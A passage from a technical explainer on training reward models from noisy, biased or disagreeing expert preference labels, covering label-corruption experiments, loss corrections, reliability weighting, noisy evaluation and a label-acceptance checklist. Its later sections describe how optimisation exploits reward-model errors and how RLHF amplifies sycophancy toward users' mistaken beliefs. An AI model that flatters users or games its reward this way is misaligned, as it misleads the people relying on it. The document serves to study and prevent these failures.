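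A 2024 workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, proposed adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well an annotator can be expected to judge. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, reward models using the adjusted formula gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did.

### Shared errors get firmer with more labels

Now suppose all the experts share a bias towards length, and choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model scores the longer answer log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. With 100 such labels, the estimate of this gap is uncertain by about 0.4 points either way, so the model might miss the bias. With 10,000 labels, the uncertainty falls to 0.04 points, and the model will learn the bias almost exactly.

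Working conditions could produce a bias of this kind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress may change which answers annotators reward. If a whole team works under the same strain, its members' preferences could shift together, and agreement checks would not catch the change. There is a plan for testing this hypothesis, but nobody has yet shown that the effect occurs. A developer can still make it less likely by not having annotators compare supportive answers right after a day of reviewing self-harm content.

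### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs. Wu trained two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), several times each from different random starting points.

Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy on untouched test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. The formula above predicts that the gap for close pairs halves at 25%, which lies between the two results.

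The swaps also changed what the models relied on. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model reversed its preference on 11% of test pairs, and most of these reversals must have cancelled out in the accuracy figure. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Accuracy alone would have shown a developer almost none of these changes.

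In another condition, Wu chose which 30% of labels to swap. Swapping the labels on pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is hard to reconcile with the loss function, under which a wrong label causes the largest update on a pair with a large gap. The result needs replicating before anyone uses it to decide which labels to spend money checking.

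Replacing labels at random does less harm than swapping them, because about half of the random labels still favour the right answer. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced at random, 75.7% with half replaced, and 53.2% with all replaced. Systematically shifting the labels did little harm, leaving accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. This result doesn't rule out harm from shared bias, because RewardBench would reveal a learned preference for length or caution only if its pairs happened to penalise it.

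Some projects ask experts for answer keys instead of preferences and reward a model when its answer matches the key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error in such keys. Accuracy fell measurably when 20–30% of the keys were wrong. When half were wrong, every improved training algorithm tested still did 3.1 to 7.3% worse than the ordinary algorithm trained on correct keys.

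All these studies added artificial errors. A developer deciding whom to hire would learn more from comparing two reward models trained on the same pairs, one with experts' labels and the other with ordinary annotators' labels. MultiPref, a public dataset labelled by both groups, might allow this comparison. In 2024, Yan and colleagues compared only the labels. AI annotators agreed with the trained in-house group about 64% of the time, slightly less often than members of the public did.

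### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows the error rate, it can change the loss so that random errors cancel on average. For two-way labels that flip at rate e,

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded verdict − e × loss for the opposite verdict] / (1 − 2e)

When 18% of labels are flipped at random, the corrected loss is 1.28 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.28 times the loss on the opposite label. Averaged over the flips, it equals the loss on error-free labels.

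The error rate e is hard to find from the labels alone, because an observed 71% preference for A could be a true 71% with no errors or a true 83% with 18% of labels flipped. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) therefore uses a small set of trusted labels. The method covers ratings of single answers as good or bad. It allows a different error rate for each answer, and separate rates for good answers marked bad and bad answers marked good. A small neural network estimates these rates and uses them to reconstruct the true ratings. Training adjusts the estimates until the reconstructed ratings resemble the trusted ratings of similar answers. The reward model trains on the corrected loss with those rates.

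To test it, Pan and colleagues took three public datasets, set aside 5% of the labels as trusted, and flipped some of the others. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the correct labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
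| Correction with one error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best rival method (TrainRef) | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Correction also raised Qwen3-8B's safety score after reinforcement learning with these reward models. On HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, the model scored 0.67 without correction, 0.75 with TrainRef and 0.79 with CleanRM. Both methods use trusted labels, so having some may matter more than the exact method.

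The method has two limitations for expert panels. It does not yet cover comparisons between two answers. It also needs trusted labels, which the paper suggests getting from expert audits or repeated annotation. If the annotators are already experts, the developer needs verdicts that are better than an expert's. Several independent specialists plus an outside check might provide them.

SelectiveRM, which Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, needs no trusted labels. It leaves out a set share of the labels, the ones that conflict most with labels on similar answers. In a similar test, R² on HelpSteer rose from 0.09 to 0.31, but after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's score on HarmBench rose only from 0.727 to 0.745. Pan, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the errors look systematic. Like filtering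 by agreement, it can also discard a correct label that most annotators would not have given.

### Weighting labels by reliability

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), the method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, works with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. DPO scores an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training.

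After estimating each annotator's reliability by a Dawid–Skene calculation, RGPO weights the votes on each pair and measures how lopsided they are. It then multiplies the pair's loss by

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(s))

where s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. (A scaling constant inside the brackets is 1 here.) The weights differ less than one might expect. A unanimous pair gets 0.88, and a pair that five equally reliable annotators split 3–2 gets 0.51.

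The main test used MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. RGPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6%. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%, though results on another benchmark improved.

Much of the Llama gain probably came from leaving out doubtful pairs. RGPO classed 29% of pairs as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under a simple vote. Removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence instead brought ordinary DPO to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain. RGPO still reached 45.4% without the weights, but fell to 42.5%, below ordinary DPO, without the reliability estimates.

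The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators. The researchers treated all the labels listed first as one person's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. They still saw gains on most measures, but a score for a list position is a poor measure of any one annotator's reliability. Keeping a code for each annotator would have avoided this problem with almost no extra work.

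### Predicting a range of opinion

Other reward models try to predict how opinions spread. *Diverging Preferences* gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. Under the usual formula for such models,

P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean gap of 1 with a combined spread of 2 and a mean gap of 0.5 with a combined spread of 1 both give 69%, so a plain record of who won cannot separate weak preferences from divided ones. The method in *Diverging Preferences* therefore also uses ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. Its model picked the preferred answer 66% of the time on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. Given one disputed pair and one undisputed pair, it would identify the disputed one about 62% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

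*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a full distribution of scores, which can have two peaks if people fall into two camps. Its predictions had several peaks more often for answers that divided people in repeated human ratings. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly trains AI judges to match the whole distribution of human preferences.

Predictions of annotator disagreement may be least reliable on the most divisive items, where developers need them most. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variance in ratings, but models often underestimated how strongly people opposed each other on those items. It recommends assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide opinion and fewer to the rest.

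Treating real differences in preference as errors can also make performance worse. *PrefMoE* (2026) increased the pool of annotators from 10 to 100 in simulated control tasks while keeping the number of labelled pairs the same. A method that filters out wrong labels then performed notably worse, because the added annotators had different preferences and were not making mistakes. The performance of a model that used different sub-models for different kinds of preference hardly changed.

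### What the methods cannot recover

A corrected loss removes the average effect of random errors, but the developer still needs the extra labels. None of these methods can account for a consideration that no expert noticed. If every physician on a panel overlooks the same drug interaction, their labels are unanimous, RGPO gives them its highest weight, and a distributional model predicts a single sharp peak.

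Programs that estimate error rates from the labels alone have the same weakness. One such program, Cleanlab, flags labels that don't fit the pattern of the others. In the SelectiveRM paper, it flagged 3.6% of labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another public dataset. A low figure may mean that the labels are accurate or that the labelers all made the same mistakes. A figure near 50% may mean only that the program could hardly predict the labels.

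If each expert judges each pair only once, no method can determine why they disagree. An even split could mean that half of a profession always prefers A, or that every member is undecided. Showing experts the same pair again, without telling them it is a repeat, can distinguish the two cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the rate at which two experts disagree, minus the rate at which experts reverse their own verdicts, gives the part of the disagreement due to lasting differences between them.

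### Testing a reward model against noisy labels

The labels in a test set contain errors too, and these make good models look worse than they are. If a model picks the better answer with probability a, a judge does so with probability p, and their errors are independent, the model's measured accuracy is

a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

The table uses judges who are right 82% of the time.

| Model's true accuracy | Measured against one judge | Measured against a majority of three | Measured against a majority of five |
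|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 92% | 96% |
| 90% | 76% | 83% | 87% |
| 80% | 69% | 75% | 78% |

Two of these judges agree with each other on 71% of pairs. The model that is right 90% of the time agrees with one of them on 76%, so a model can agree with a judge more often than the judges agree with each other. Matching the judges' 71% doesn't show that a model is accurate enough, since such a model could be right only about 82% of the time.

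Wu reports that researchers and annotators agreed on 63% of the labels in HH-RLHF. If both groups were equally accurate and made errors independently, each was right about 75% of the time, so a perfect reward model would score about 75% against these labels. A model that scored 61% would then have a true accuracy of about 72%.

Shared errors are worse, because they can put models in the wrong order. In the earlier example, one pair in five misleads the panel, and each judge is 80% likely to be wrong on those pairs. Against one judge's labels, a perfect model scores about 70%, while a model that gets every misleading pair wrong and every other pair right scores about 82%. Against the majority vote of nine judges, the scores are 80% and 99%. Since adding judges widens the biased model's lead, a test set needs some pairs whose answers come from outside the panel, such as pairs with planted faults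 or code that can be checked by running it.

The instructions also affect test labels. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), experts recruited at $250 an hour judged long answers to questions that often included images. Three experts judged each item, and the label was decided by majority vote. The team reports that telling the experts to focus on major errors and also look for omissions was a key improvement.

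### Why hard optimisation magnifies errors

Training against a reward model favors answers that score highly, whether because they are good or because the model overrates them. The simplest form of this selection is best-of-N, in which a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If true quality and scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the highest-scoring of 4 answers scores, on average, 1.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its true quality is only 0.7 above. For 64 answers, the figures are 3.3 and 1.7. The overestimate more than doubles even though the reward model is the same.

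Quality still improves in that example, but with worse errors it may not. Wu trained reward models on labels half of which had been swapped, then used them to choose among up to 64 answers. As the number of answers grew, the models' scores for their chosen answers kept rising, but the quality of those answers was no better than if they had been picked at random. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on unswapped labels, so the test shows how much of that model's signal was lost, and people might have rated the answers differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can reduce true performance.

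A shared bias grows more predictably. Under the usual training objective, the ideal final model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β), where β is the weight on staying close to the starting model. If physicians choosing between equally good answers prefer the one that says to see a doctor 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score that answer 0.41 points higher. If the starting model gives this advice in 20% of its answers, the trained model gives it in 27% when β is 1, 65% when β is 0.2 and 94% when β is 0.1.

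Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each question containing a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of questions. As N grew, best-of-N made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

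They suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote a question also labels the answers, since that person may share the misconception in the question. They haven't tested this, but in many expert projects the same person does both, and having a colleague label the pairs instead is an easy precaution.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making agreement more common. Using the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they have not tested it in a full training run. The same approach might work for other biases, such as those toward length or needless caution, but only if the developer already knows about them.

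Yan and colleagues take a more general precaution. They train several scoring heads on a shared model, and optimise a mix of the main score and the lowest of the alternatives:

objective = λ × (result under the main score) + (1 − λ) × (worst result under the alternatives)

This method beat standard training on most of the paper's benchmarks. It protects against errors on which the heads differ, but heads trained on the same biased labels will all overrate the same answers. Caution is needed even with perfect labels. In the paper's toy problem with eight questions, eight answers and an ideal annotator, the reward model was still wrong in places because the labels covered only some of the combinations.

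The most direct check is to ask experts to compare answers from successive stages of training, without telling them which came first. If the reward keeps rising after the experts stop preferring the newer answers, the developer should stop training or collect labels on the new kinds of answer.

### An acceptance checklist

A developer who buys labels should agree with the supplier before work starts on what information will come with them, because no one can reconstruct much of it later. The same list applies to labels collected in-house.

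Written reasons are useful, but they don't prove that a label is right. Wu showed 50 online participants the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked why it was better. In 91% of 200 trials, participants did not report the switch, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected. Specialists might notice the switch more often, but it is still safer to collect the reason while both answers are on the screen.

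Ghafouri and colleagues say that checking a dataset's validity requires repeated items, reworded items, random order, and several items for each quality. The table includes the first three.

| Item | What the supplier should provide | Reason to investigate or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before filtering | Percent agreement and kappa on a random sample of pairs, before anyone discards labels, and the share discarded later | The only figure comes from filtered labels |
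| Repeat rates | Results of blind repeats after about two weeks with the sides swapped, plus some reworded questions | There are no repeats, or judges saw their earlier verdicts |
| Judges per item | The number of judges on each pair and the rule for adding more | Test pairs have one judge, or extra judges saw only disputed pairs and the agreement figure includes them |
| Instructions | The exact wording, the reference examples and the date of every change | The rules changed partway through and nobody marked which labels came before |
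| Individual labels | Each judge's code, verdict, strength of preference and reason, with the date and the side each answer was on | The file contains only majority verdicts, or no judge codes |
| Known biases | How often judges chose the longer, more cautious or more agreeable answer, and their accuracy on pairs with planted faults | Judges favour one of these features even when the answer that has it is the faulty one |
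| Independence | Who wrote the questions, who judged them, and any stake the judges have in the result | Authors labelled answers to their own questions, or all judges saw the same order |
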